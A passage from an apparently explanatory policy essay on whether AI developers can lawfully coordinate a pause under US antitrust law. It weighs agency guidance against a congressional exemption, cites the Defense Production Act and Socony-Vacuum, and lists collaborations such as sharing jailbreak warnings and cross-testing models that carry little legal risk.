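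The administration was unsympathetic, as "moat-digging" suggests, and Andrew Ferguson of the FTC has also accused the leading companies of trying to keep out competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among members of Congress and smaller technology companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, although they accept that safety talks should take place and want to control how the talks are structured. The suspicion is fair, because a joint slowdown would protect the companies that are ahead. But companies that were sincere would also need a joint slowdown, so their motives cannot settle whether an exemption is a good idea.

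Most of the antitrust experts who answered a survey on the question in November wanted guidance from the agencies rather than an exemption. Felstead similarly opposes a general exemption for AI labs and wants the agencies to explain when they would judge a pausing arrangement under the rule of reason. Guidance is quicker than a statute and easier to correct. But like a business review letter, it would not stop a private lawsuit such as *Buist*, and only Congress can offer that protection.

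Congress has provided limited antitrust protection before. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for actions taken under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic. An AI version could limit the talks to named dangers, require an official to attend, require minutes and expire after a year or two. It would leave a record that outsiders could check, unlike the companies' talks in September.

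Informal government approval would not give the developers antitrust immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and gone along with their scheme to support prices, but the Supreme Court did not grant them immunity on that basis. The White House accord of September 29 also does not protect its signatories if their regular meetings on standards turn into talks about launch dates.

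### What companies may still do together

Most of the collaboration developers have tried so far carries no serious legal risk. They can warn each other about jailbreaks and intrusions, share accounts of incidents once they have removed commercial details, and test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Felstead lists further options, such as pooling computing power for safety work or building models together purely for evaluations. Few of these would need more than ordinary legal care, provided no one discusses prices, customers or release plans.

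Companies can also use common tests if each then makes its own release decision, and they can hire the same auditor as long as a bad result for one does not oblige the others to stop. A developer can adopt a strict rule for its own models and publish it, and customers can refuse to buy from developers that have no such rule. But companies cannot safely promise each other to wait. A careful company can thus learn from its rivals that its model is dangerous and hold it back, but it has no lawful way to make sure that they hold back theirs.

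Companies may also lobby together for a law that would bind them all. US courts protect joint petitions to the government even when the petitioners want a rule that would harm their competitors. Amodei's November outline takes this route, which corresponds to Alaga and Schuett's fourth version. Such a law would also apply to developers that never signed an agreement. In June, Felstead called legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.
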